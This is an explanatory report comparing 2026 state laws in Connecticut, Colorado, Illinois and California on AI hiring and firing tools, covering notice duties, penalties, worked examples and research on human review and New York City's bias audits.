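The safest place for the notice is the application form, because the hospital can then show that each applicant received it in time. If the hospital later uses software to decide which current nurses to discipline, it must notify them before it decides, but the act doesn't specify how long before. A page in the handbook might be enough if it describes the tool and its use in discipline.

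The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) introduces the list of items with the phrase "If the decision is not adverse", which seems to come from an earlier version of the bill. The act has no such condition, so rejected applicants must get the notice too.

A separate duty applies when the tool interacts with people. If CareRank also interviewed applicants by phone in a realistic voice, the hospital would have to ensure that they were told in plain language that they were interacting with AEDT. The hospital could skip this disclosure if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were interacting with AEDT, but it would still have to give the written notice.

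### Uses too minor to need a notice

Suppose instead that a recruiter reads all 240 applications, picks 40 and only then opens the ranking. If she changes nothing, the ranking didn't alter any outcome, and the hospital owed no notice. If the ranking leads her to replace one applicant with another, it altered the outcome for both of them. The hospital has to give notice before the decision, when it can't yet know which will happen, so it should notify everyone or keep the ranking away from the recruiter.

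Some uses are clearly exempt. Software that only books interview times is incidental to the decision. A chart of applicants' average years of experience is purely statistical, as long as nobody relies on it to choose between applicants. The act also exempts spreadsheets and databases, but only if they don't materially influence a decision, so a spreadsheet formula that scores nurses could still require notice.

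A filter that rejects anyone without a nursing license is a harder case. The software makes the decision by itself, but a recruiter would have rejected the same people, so the filter arguably doesn't alter the outcome. The hospital would gain little from arguing this, because it could cover the filter by adding one sentence to its notice.

*SB 435, An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections For Employees* (2026), the Connecticut Hospital Association's testimony on a different bill, said that hospitals' systems help staff organize information and identify qualified candidates but do not make employment decisions independently. That would not exempt CareRank under SB 5, because even though a person makes the final choice, the ranking determines which 40 people can be chosen.

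### What the vendor owes the hospital

CareRank's developer must give the hospital all the information it needs for its notices, including where the tool gets its data and how it assesses that data. This duty applies only if the tool was marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed to materially influence employment decisions.

If a hospital recruiter pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them, the hospital must notify applicants, but the chatbot's developer probably has no duty to the hospital. The hospital would then struggle to explain how the chatbot assessed applicants' data, which is a good reason not to use one this way.

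The vendor can also agree to give the notices itself, under a binding contract that must state which duties it is taking on. The act appears to excuse the hospital from those duties, so if the vendor forgot to send the notices, the state would have to pursue the vendor. The contract can't transfer the hospital's responsibility for discrimination.

### "The software did it" is no defense

Since October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination in Connecticut cannot defend itself by saying that it relied on AEDT. If CareRank gives older nurses lower scores, the hospital can't escape liability by saying that the software chose the interviewees. It can still argue that there was no discrimination, or that it had a lawful reason for the result.

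The rule adds little to existing law, because blaming a tool was never a recognized defense. It also doesn't settle how an applicant can prove discrimination that nobody intended. Tanya Hughes, who directs the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, testified that courts often focus on the decision-maker's intent, which doesn't fit AI. Her testimony is summarized in the *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's Labor and Public Employees Committee. An earlier version of SB 5 would have banned discriminatory effects from automated tools, as Illinois does, but the final act leaves this out.

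The commission or a court "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing, including the testing's quality, efficacy, recency, scope and results, and how the employer responded. The General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) described testing as a defense in the March version of the bill. The final act doesn't call testing a defense, and the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it as a mitigating factor.

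Connecticut bars employers from asking for graduation dates on an initial application, but CareRank could still estimate a nurse's age from the date of her first license. Suppose the hospital tested the tool on its own applicants last spring, found that it marked down nurses with older licenses, and had the vendor remove the date. That would be strong evidence that the hospital tried to avoid discrimination. A three-year-old vendor study that didn't cover age would help the hospital very little. If the hospital had found the problem and kept using the tool unchanged, the test would help nurses who sued.

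### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. The act treats a violation as an unfair trade practice and expressly rules out private lawsuits. Workers can still bring discrimination complaints.

The penalty for failing to give notice comes from the state's general law on unfair trade practices, since the act sets none specifically for employers that fail to do so. The act's own $1,000 penalty applies only to developers of the most powerful AI models who violate its whistleblower rules. FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes § 42-110o* gives the unfair trade practices penalty as up to $5,000 per willful violation. A violation is willful if the employer knew or should have known it was breaking the law. If the hospital notified none of its 240 applicants and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $1.2 million.

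According to the State of Connecticut's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)*, courts can also issue restraining orders and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 for violating one. The same page lists actual and punitive damages, but those are awarded in the private lawsuits that SB 5 rules out.

For violations through December 31, 2027, the attorney general may give an employer 60 days to cure the problem before suing. This option covers only the first three months of the notice duties, a much shorter period than in Colorado. The act requires notice before the decision, so it is unclear how a hospital would cure a missing notice after rejecting someone.

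As in California, people who get no notice are unlikely to complain. The attorney general could find more violations by asking vendors which Connecticut employers use their tools and then checking those employers' application forms.

### How the bill finally passed

Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, had tried for three years to pass a broad AI law. Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill* reports that his bills in the first two years focused on algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 bill would have required developers to use "reasonable care" to prevent such discrimination, the same standard as Colorado's first law (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024, via LegiScan).

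In 2025 Maroney removed two sections on discrimination from the AI bill hours before the Senate vote, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The Senate passed the bill, but Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Lamont feared that regulation would keep technology companies from growing in Connecticut or moving there, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

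In 2026 Lamont proposed his own bills on children's use of social media and chatbots, and on a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules. CT Mirror (2026) reports that legislators put parts of these bills into SB 5 and that Lamont reached a deal with Maroney. Lamont could no longer veto the employment rules without losing his own proposals. The Senate passed the combined bill 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1.

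Legislators also weakened the employment sections. The committee version, described by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), would have required employers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to let people examine and correct data they had not supplied themselves. It would also have let workers complain to the human rights commission if they got no advance notice. The final act has none of these provisions.

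The right to correct data was probably the worst loss. The bill's sponsors had compared it to federal credit law, which lets people dispute the information behind a credit decision. Maroney told the Senate that "sometimes these machines get things wrong", according to CT Mirror. Under SB 5, if CareRank misreads a nurse's ten years of hospital work as one year, she has no right to have the hospital correct it.

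### What business and the unions said

CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, opposed the employment sections even after the cuts. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), CBIA vice president Chris Davis warned that the sections "could unintentionally penalize employers for using common, lawful tools". CBIA also said the no-defense rule would expand employers' liability. Both complaints seem overstated, since employers can keep using lawful tools if they give notice, and they were already responsible for discriminatory decisions made with software. Small employers have a fair complaint about paperwork, because the act doesn't exempt them.

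CBIA took credit for narrowing the definition of covered technology, limiting the disclosures, protecting trade secrets and leaving enforcement to the attorney general. The Connecticut Hospital Association had asked legislators to remove the employment sections. Its *SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) said the March bill presumed that using AI in employment was discriminatory. The final act contains no such presumption.

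Unions supported SB 5 but wanted more. Rochelle Palache of SEIU 32BJ, a service workers' union, called it a "promising start" and asked for a right to sue. Many unions put more effort into a separate bill, SB 435, which would have let employees sue. It would also have required an appeal with human review and a yearly independent bias audit, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026).

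Andrew Yackel, an organizer for Teamsters Local 671, testified that cameras scored his members throughout their shifts and sent the results to a dashboard they could not see. SB 435 would have given them a way to challenge decisions based on those scores. SB 5 requires notice before an employer uses such scores to discipline or fire someone, but its exclusion for productivity monitoring may weaken even that requirement. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted SB 435 to also ban any tool that failed its audit.

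Business groups said the audits would cost tens of thousands of dollars per system. Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, also opposed SB 435, saying its audits and human reviews would slow hiring and raise costs. LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) shows no floor vote on the bill. Its last entry is a committee's approval on April 17, four days before the Senate passed SB 5.

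## One hiring decision and one firing under the four states' laws

Suppose an online furniture retailer has a customer support center in each of the four states, and none of its staff belong to a union. It uses the same two products at every center. One ranks job applicants, and the other scores support agents each week on the calls they handle. In November 2027, when all the main duties will be in force unless a legislature or court changes them, the retailer rejects an applicant because of the ranking and fires an agent because of the scores. The rights of the applicant and the agent depend heavily on the state.

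### The rejected applicant

At each center, 500 people apply for support jobs. The software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. A 58-year-old applicant ranks 310th, and the retailer rejects her without anyone reading her application.

Colorado gives her the most rights. The retailer must post a notice before it uses the ranking, and within 30 days after rejecting her it must describe the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask which product it used and what kinds of data went in, correct factual errors, and ask for a trained person to reconsider her application. The retailer can refuse this review if it isn't commercially reasonable. Cody Barela, a technology lawyer in Denver, says in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) that reviewing every rejected candidate might not be feasible for businesses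 with thousands of applications. This retailer has 450 unread applications in Colorado, so it would have a harder time making that argument.

In Connecticut, she gets a more detailed notice before the decision, including the product's name and the sources of her data, but nothing afterward. Connecticut's final act does not require explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights or human review, although Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* groups the state's law with Colorado's as emphasizing all three.

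In Illinois the retailer must give notice that it uses AI, but until the state adopts rules, a vague line in the job posting may be enough. The retailer could also argue that it owes the notice only to employees, because the statute uses that word. Nobody has to read her application or explain the rejection.

California's SB 947 doesn't help a job applicant. But because the retailer is large enough for the state's privacy rules to apply and the software made this decision without a human, the retailer must notify her before it uses the ranking and explain on request how the software reached its result. According to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), the privacy agency also requires businesses to conduct a risk assessment before using AI in hiring decisions. Colorado and Connecticut don't require a risk assessment.

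If the retailer skips its notices, she can complain to the attorney general in Colorado or Connecticut, or to the privacy agency in California, but she can't sue over the missing notice in those states. In Illinois she can bring her own claim, because HB 3773 makes failure to give notice a civil rights violation. She would file a charge with the Department of Human Rights and could later go to court, although she would first have to show that the notice duty protects applicants.

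### The fired agent

The scoring product flags a support agent after three weeks of low scores. The scores are wrong because a software fault records every call she passes to a supervisor as dropped. A manager checks the flag against the call log, which contains the same error, and fires her.

In California, the manager's check probably satisfies SB 947, since the act allows a reviewer to corroborate a score using the data behind it. The retailer must give her a written notice when it tells her she has lost her job, and must describe her data if she asks. A description that included "61 dropped calls in October" would let her spot the mistake, but the act would not require the retailer to correct the log or reconsider the firing.

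Colorado would allow the retailer to fire her with no human involved, which California forbids, but it would give her stronger rights afterward. She can dispute the log, because whether she dropped a call is a matter of fact. She can also ask for a review by someone who must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which would probably include recordings of the calls. A reviewer who listened to a few of them would find the fault. The retailer could hardly call such a review commercially unreasonable for a single firing.

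An agent whose data is wrong is better off in Colorado if her manager in California would have trusted the log anyway. But if the employer in Colorado uses a system that fires people automatically, she is better off in California, because even a review that succeeds a month later leaves her without a month's pay.

Her right to notice in Connecticut depends on the act's exclusion for decisions "made with respect to" productivity monitoring, whose scope lawyers describe differently. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* lists productivity tools among the covered technology when employers use them for discipline or termination. Ogletree Deakins lists decisions relating to productivity monitoring among the exclusions. If the act covers her firing, the retailer had to give her written notice before making the decision; otherwise, it owed her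 none. She has no right to an explanation or a review in either case.

Illinois requires the retailer only to give notice that it uses AI, and only if the product infers its scores instead of applying a fixed formula. If the fault affects all groups of agents equally, the state's discrimination law gives the agent no claim over her firing.

### If the ranking favors younger applicants

Suppose that 200 of the 500 applicants at each center are 40 or older. The recruiter reads 11 of their applications (5.5%) and 39 of the 300 from younger people (13%). The older group's rate is 42% of the younger group's, far below the 80% guideline. The same two-proportion test used for the Illinois warehouse gives z ≈ 2.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

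Illinois has the clearest rule for this, since the retailer must justify a ranking with this effect even if the retailer intended no bias. The rule is especially useful to applicants in age cases, because the federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the main federal age discrimination statute.

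California's civil rights regulations also cover unequal effects. Some lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the weight the regulations give to bias testing amounts to a "backdoor mandate" for audits. That term is a little strong, since an employer can lawfully skip the testing.

In Colorado, the applicant would have to bring a bias claim under the state's older discrimination law, because the new act doesn't create one. But the Colorado General Assembly ruled out two defenses, so the retailer can't escape liability by blaming the software or by proving that it sent every required notice.

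Connecticut likewise bars the retailer from using the software as a defense, but SB 5 leaves unclear whether the applicant can win by showing unequal results without proving intent to discriminate.

The fired agent could make similar arguments if the fault mostly harmed older agents, perhaps because they handled more of the complaints that need a supervisor. California could also seek a $500 penalty under SB 947, which bans using an automated decision system to violate civil rights law.

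### The laws side by side

California bans some firings and requires a human check before others. Illinois regulates the outcome of the decision. Colorado and Connecticut mainly require employers to explain their use of the technology, though Connecticut requires this only in advance. In May 2026, Jennifer Betts, who advises employers at Ogletree Deakins, told Bloomberg Government that legislatures had "coalesced around" telling people about the tools as the best way to protect them. That fairly described Colorado and Connecticut, but Illinois and California then enacted laws that go beyond disclosure.

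The California column covers SB 947 except where it mentions other rules.

| | California | Illinois | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Discipline and firing | Hiring, discipline, firing, promotion, pay and other terms | Hiring, firing and pay | Hiring, promotion, discipline, firing, training and other terms |
| AI involvement that triggers the duty | Employer relies primarily on the output | Any AI use in a covered decision (notice); discriminatory effect (liability) | Output materially influences the decision | Output is a substantial factor |
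| Notice before | None | Required, but with no rules on content or timing | Required; a public posting is enough | Required in writing, with six items |
| Notice after | When the employer announces the decision | None | Within 30 days of an adverse decision | None |
| Human review | Before the decision | None | Afterward, on request, if commercially reasonable | None |
| Bias liability | Separate civil rights rules, which cover effects | Covers effects, without proof of intent | Existing discrimination law; vendor may share liability | Existing discrimination law; using AI is no defense |
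| Enforcer | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Department of Human Rights and affected people | Attorney general; affected people for bias | Attorney general; affected people for bias |
| Maximum penalty | $500 per violation | $16,000, rising to $70,000 for repeat violations, plus damages | $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the person is elderly | $5,000 per willful violation of the notice rules |
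| Start date | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 (HB 3773); June 1, 2027 (SB 3777) | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 (bias); October 1, 2027 (notice) |

### Forty people without a notice

Suppose the retailer fails to send a required notice to 40 people in each state. In California these are 40 fired employees, because SB 947 requires no notice to applicants. In Colorado and Connecticut they are 40 rejected applicants. Counting one violation per person gives:

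- California: 40 × $500 = $20,000
- Colorado: 40 × $20,000 = $800,000
- Connecticut: 40 × $5,000 = $200,000

The Connecticut figure uses the cap for willful violations in FindLaw's *§ 42-110o. Civil penalties* (2025).

Colorado's total could be higher. Justia's *Section 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2020) counts a violation of any provision separately for each consumer or transaction involved. A retailer that skipped both the advance notice and the later explanation could face $1.6 million. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* also lists a higher maximum of $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person. If ten of the 40 applicants were elderly and each person counted once, the total could reach $1.1 million (30 × $20,000 + 10 × $50,000).

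These amounts don't match the harm to the worker. Losing a job is usually worse than not getting one, yet the penalty for the 40 firings in California is one-fortieth of the maximum penalty for the 40 rejections in Colorado.

No similar figure can be calculated for Illinois, because HB 3773 sets no penalty for each missing notice and the general civil rights penalties rise with an employer's past violations. Most of the cost would probably come from damages and legal fees, which depend on whether the tool discriminated. If the recruiter had read older applicants' files at the same 13% rate, she would have read 26 of them instead of 11, a difference of 15. If the retailer hires one in five of the people whose applications it reads, about three of those 15 would have got jobs. At $40,000 each, their lost wages would total $120,000, before legal fees and penalties. If the ranking had treated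 both age groups alike, those lost wages would be zero, even if the retailer had never told anyone that it used AI.

The retailer would probably pay much less than the Colorado and Connecticut figures. A court in either state can set a lower amount. In November 2027 the retailer may also get 60 days to fix the problem first, and neither attorney general's office can examine every employer.

The court order in xAI's case may still prevent Colorado from acting, although Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that the replacement law left "really nothing to litigate".

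California's $20,000 is different because SB 947's signed text sets a flat $500 penalty instead of a maximum. The main uncertainty in California is whether the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor brings a case.

Sending the notices is also risky. Marentette (2026), in *Colorado and Connecticut Update State AI Laws, Go Different Directions*, compares them with pay transparency rules, which led workers to ask more questions and gave them more information to challenge employers with. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, doubts that a notice will protect the person who reads it, but told Bloomberg Government that enough accumulated information could eventually produce "a reckoning". A discrimination suit by thousands of applicants could cost the retailer far more than failing to send 40 notices.

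### Who falls through

The drivers who deliver the retailer's furniture work as independent contractors. An app scores their routes and closes the accounts of drivers with low scores. The notice and review rules in California, Colorado and Connecticut don't protect these drivers unless they can show they are really employees. Illinois law might give them a discrimination claim if they meet its definition of employee, but it doesn't require a review of the closed account.

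Colorado's act protects employees, job applicants who live in the state, and anyone whose "opportunity in Colorado" an employer evaluates. A Denver resident applying to work from home for the Illinois center would therefore have rights under the act, and so would someone in Wyoming applying for a job at the Colorado center.

Connecticut's definition of a substantial factor refers to decisions about "an individual in the state". A Hartford resident working from home for the Illinois center probably qualifies. A Massachusetts resident working from home for the Connecticut center may not, even though her manager and most of her colleagues are in Connecticut. California's SB 947 doesn't address remote work, but the state's courts usually give weight to where an employee works.

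An agent who works from home in Georgia for the California center would probably have no rights under any of these laws, although the same software scores her and the same manager can fire her. Federal discrimination law would still apply to her.

California's privacy rules help people who apply to the retailer, but not those who apply to a city, most nonprofits or a small shop. An employer outside these rules can let software reject an applicant without telling her, as long as it doesn't discriminate. Even at a large company, the rules don't apply if a qualified recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking.

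Government workers may have less protection in Colorado and Connecticut. SB 947 expressly covers cities and school districts, while the Colorado and Connecticut laws regulate a "person doing business" in the state. A school district could argue that it doesn't do business. Colorado's exemptions for health care and insurance don't extend to employment decisions, so hospitals and insurers can't rely on them when hiring or firing.

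### How multistate employers plan to comply

There is still little public evidence of what large employers will do. The CHRO Association (2026), which represents heads of HR, calls a patchwork of state rules inevitable and says it will watch how its members approach compliance. No large employer appears to have announced that it will follow one state's rules nationwide.

A national HR department could easily get the rules wrong. Even the association's summary lists Colorado and Illinois among the places that require audits and regular bias testing, though neither state imposes a general duty to test.

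Advisers mostly recommend that employers start with an inventory of their AI tools. LexBlog tells Connecticut employers to list their résumé screeners, interview analyzers, ranking tools and promotion software, then set up a process for giving notices on time. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* advises companies to identify which tools the Colorado act covers. Employers have reason not to rely entirely on a vendor's description. Barela warned that some vendors might call their products mere organizing tools to avoid obligations, but a product that decides which 50 applications a recruiter reads does more than organize them.

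Marentette, of the HR consultancy Berkshire, also recommends checking the vendor's own bias research, writing the required disclosures into vendor contracts, and offering a human review or another form of assessment. He suggests regular bias audits too. These audits make sense for a multistate employer because the same audit can help it defend a claim in all four states. The employer should still compare results separately by state, since a commute score that is harmless in one city may exclude most Black applicants in another.

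The retailer could follow a single national standard for some duties with little extra work. A notice written for Connecticut would satisfy Colorado's advance-notice requirement if the retailer added instructions for getting more information, and it would probably satisfy the Illinois statute. Keeping screening data for four years, as California requires, would cover the shorter periods in Colorado and Illinois.

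The human check before a firing is also worth adopting everywhere. If the retailer fires 150 people a year outside California because of software flags, and each check takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, the checks would cost $18,000 a year. The retailer would avoid firing some good employees by mistake, and it would have better evidence if employees it did fire sued. The reviewer should meet Colorado's stricter standard for training and evidence.

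Offering Colorado's later review to every applicant is harder to justify commercially, because a national employer may reject tens of thousands of people a year. Most employers will probably offer it only in the states that require it. A company that promised it everywhere and then ignored requests could also face claims that it had deceived applicants.

The notices to fired employees need some wording that differs by state. California's must be a separate document stating that a human corroborated the output, and the retailer can't truthfully send that statement to employees in other states unless a human corroborated the output in their cases too. SB 947's exemption from similar notice rules doesn't cover Colorado's, because California can't waive another state's requirements.

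Employers preparing in December 2026 need the Colorado notices first, in January. They have until July to add California's human check and until October to expand the advance notice for Connecticut.

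## Evidence on whether human review, notices and bias audits work

Researchers have tested human review, notices and bias audits, the main measures that the 2026 laws require or encourage. Nearly all of this work is about hiring, so it applies only indirectly to California's rules on firing.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the US screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants made their first set of choices without help and the next three sets with AI recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased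 it was.

For the high-paid jobs, participants chose both white candidates this often:

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring white candidates | Participants who chose both |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

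People copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, like those used in workplace bias training. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

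The participants were recruited online and paid, and they had nothing at stake. In 15% of the screenings they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those screenings, but a recruiter with more time and a reputation to protect would probably still read more carefully than the participants did.

The candidates were also equally qualified, so following the AI was not a mistake in any single case, and the bias was visible only across many cases. A manager who reviews one file at a time may similarly approve 50 reasonable-looking decisions without noticing that most went against older workers.

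Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could use or skip the list, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity:

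- the software's top suggestions alone: 0.70
- recruiters who skipped the suggestions: 0.81
- recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for themselves: 0.85

Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly by how hard the job seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect differences between the jobs rather than the method. A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. When recruiters used the list, its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 and the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, so they corrected some of the bias but not all of it.

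These recruiters had advantages that Wilson's participants lacked. They looked at about 106 CVs per job on average, could find candidates the software had missed, and were responsible for the final list. Jobindex also hid names and photos from them. The results show that they chose a more equal share of women, but not whether they chose better candidates.

A more accurate system can make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua, who called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, but benefited from a lower-quality one.

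Overruling hiring software more often doesn't necessarily lead to better hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a field study in which managers who overruled the software more often ended up with worse hires. The review treats human oversight as weak evidence of safety unless the people doing it have the time, information and authority to correct the system.

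### What this means for a manager checking a firing

Based on these studies, a California manager will probably agree with an automated recommendation to fire a warehouse worker if the manager has ten minutes to corroborate it and sees only the recommendation and the scanner log behind it. That check would be acceptable under SB 947 if it was genuine.

Evidence from outside the log would give the manager a better chance of catching a mistake. This should be easier than the task Wilson and colleagues set, because a wrongly flagged worker's file may contain something that contradicts the score, but the manager has to look for it. Colorado's standard for reviewers is stricter than California's and fits the research better. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review.

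Employers could also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has read the file and written down an opinion. This would cost little to try, but Wilson's experiment didn't test it, because participants saw the résumés and the recommendations together.

An employer can test its reviewers too. It could give them 20 practice files, five with errors in the log, and see how many they catch. If the reviewers approve all 20, the review isn't protecting anyone. An override rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrules the software may be careless or be using good software.

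Companies can't carefully review every rejected applicant, so they have to choose which cases to check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks decisions by how much bias seems to have affected them. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers picked cases at random. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates, so reviewing the next 4% added little.

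### New York City's experiment with audits and notices

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on notices and audits, because the city has applied it since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

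For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, as in the Illinois warehouse example. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

An audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's.

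New York City's AI hiring law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, as long as it complies with ordinary discrimination law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the notice must tell candidates they have a right to "opt out" by requesting another process or an accommodation. But the employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

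### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

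The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, 14 audits is very few for 267 employers in a city where many large companies use hiring software.

The notices seemed unlikely to help many applicants. Students who couldn't find one had typically clicked through 17 pages before giving up. Only three notices mentioned what types of data the tool used. Earlier research cited in the study found that equal opportunity statements can discourage minority applicants, so a notice may also have effects legislators didn't intend.

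Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, then collected every audit they could find through early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many of these audits revealed little about how an employer's tool worked in practice:

- The law lets employers pool data, so a company could post an audit that contained little or none of its own data. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to have posted results from the same underlying analyses.
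- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function.
- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.

Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 95/150, or 63%, and the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

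Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. That case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

*Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because an audit can contain many ratios and the second figure counts every audit with at least one below 0.8.

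Employers may also have withheld their worst results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8 for some group. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Withholding a low ratio could be a rational choice. Publishing it could give applicants evidence for a much larger discrimination case, while a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 ($1,500 × 365). In mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, so the expected penalty was close to zero.

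### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two banks use the same résumé score. One says the score counts for 50% of its decision. The other says the score counts for 30%, less than the 40% for work experience. Only the first bank needs an audit, and applicants can't check either claim. Of the 26 employers that answered the questions for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

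Some of the 23 were probably right. But when an employer posts no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no covered tool, has interpreted the law narrowly or is breaking it. The researchers called this "null compliance". Because nobody knows how many employers are covered, nobody can calculate what share of them comply.

DLA Piper describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools "ineffective". Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including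 interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But there is no sign yet of a penalty under the hiring law.

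### Do the 2026 laws have the same flaw?

California's SB 947 comes closest to repeating New York City's mistake, because employers are the first to judge whether they relied "primarily" on the software, which determines whether they owe a review and a notice. Placing the burden of proof on employers should discourage weak excuses, but only in cases that reach the Labor Commissioner or a court.

Colorado and Connecticut also let employers decide whether the law covers them, but their thresholds for coverage are lower. A bank that gives a score 30% of the weight in hiring would probably have to notify applicants in both states, because the score could change who gets the job. The presumption in Colorado's draft rules would make it even harder for an employer to deny that the software mattered.

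Illinois is the least exposed because its discrimination rule applies to discriminatory effects, however small a part the employer says the software played. But applicants still have to discover those effects without a published audit.

None of the four states copied New York City's requirement to publish a bias audit. Leaving it out avoids penalizing employers for honest testing, but it also leaves the public with no data. California and Connecticut let employers use good testing as evidence in their favor, but an employer will want to show a court only the tests that went well. Judges should ask how many tests the employer ran and whether the data came from its own applicants.

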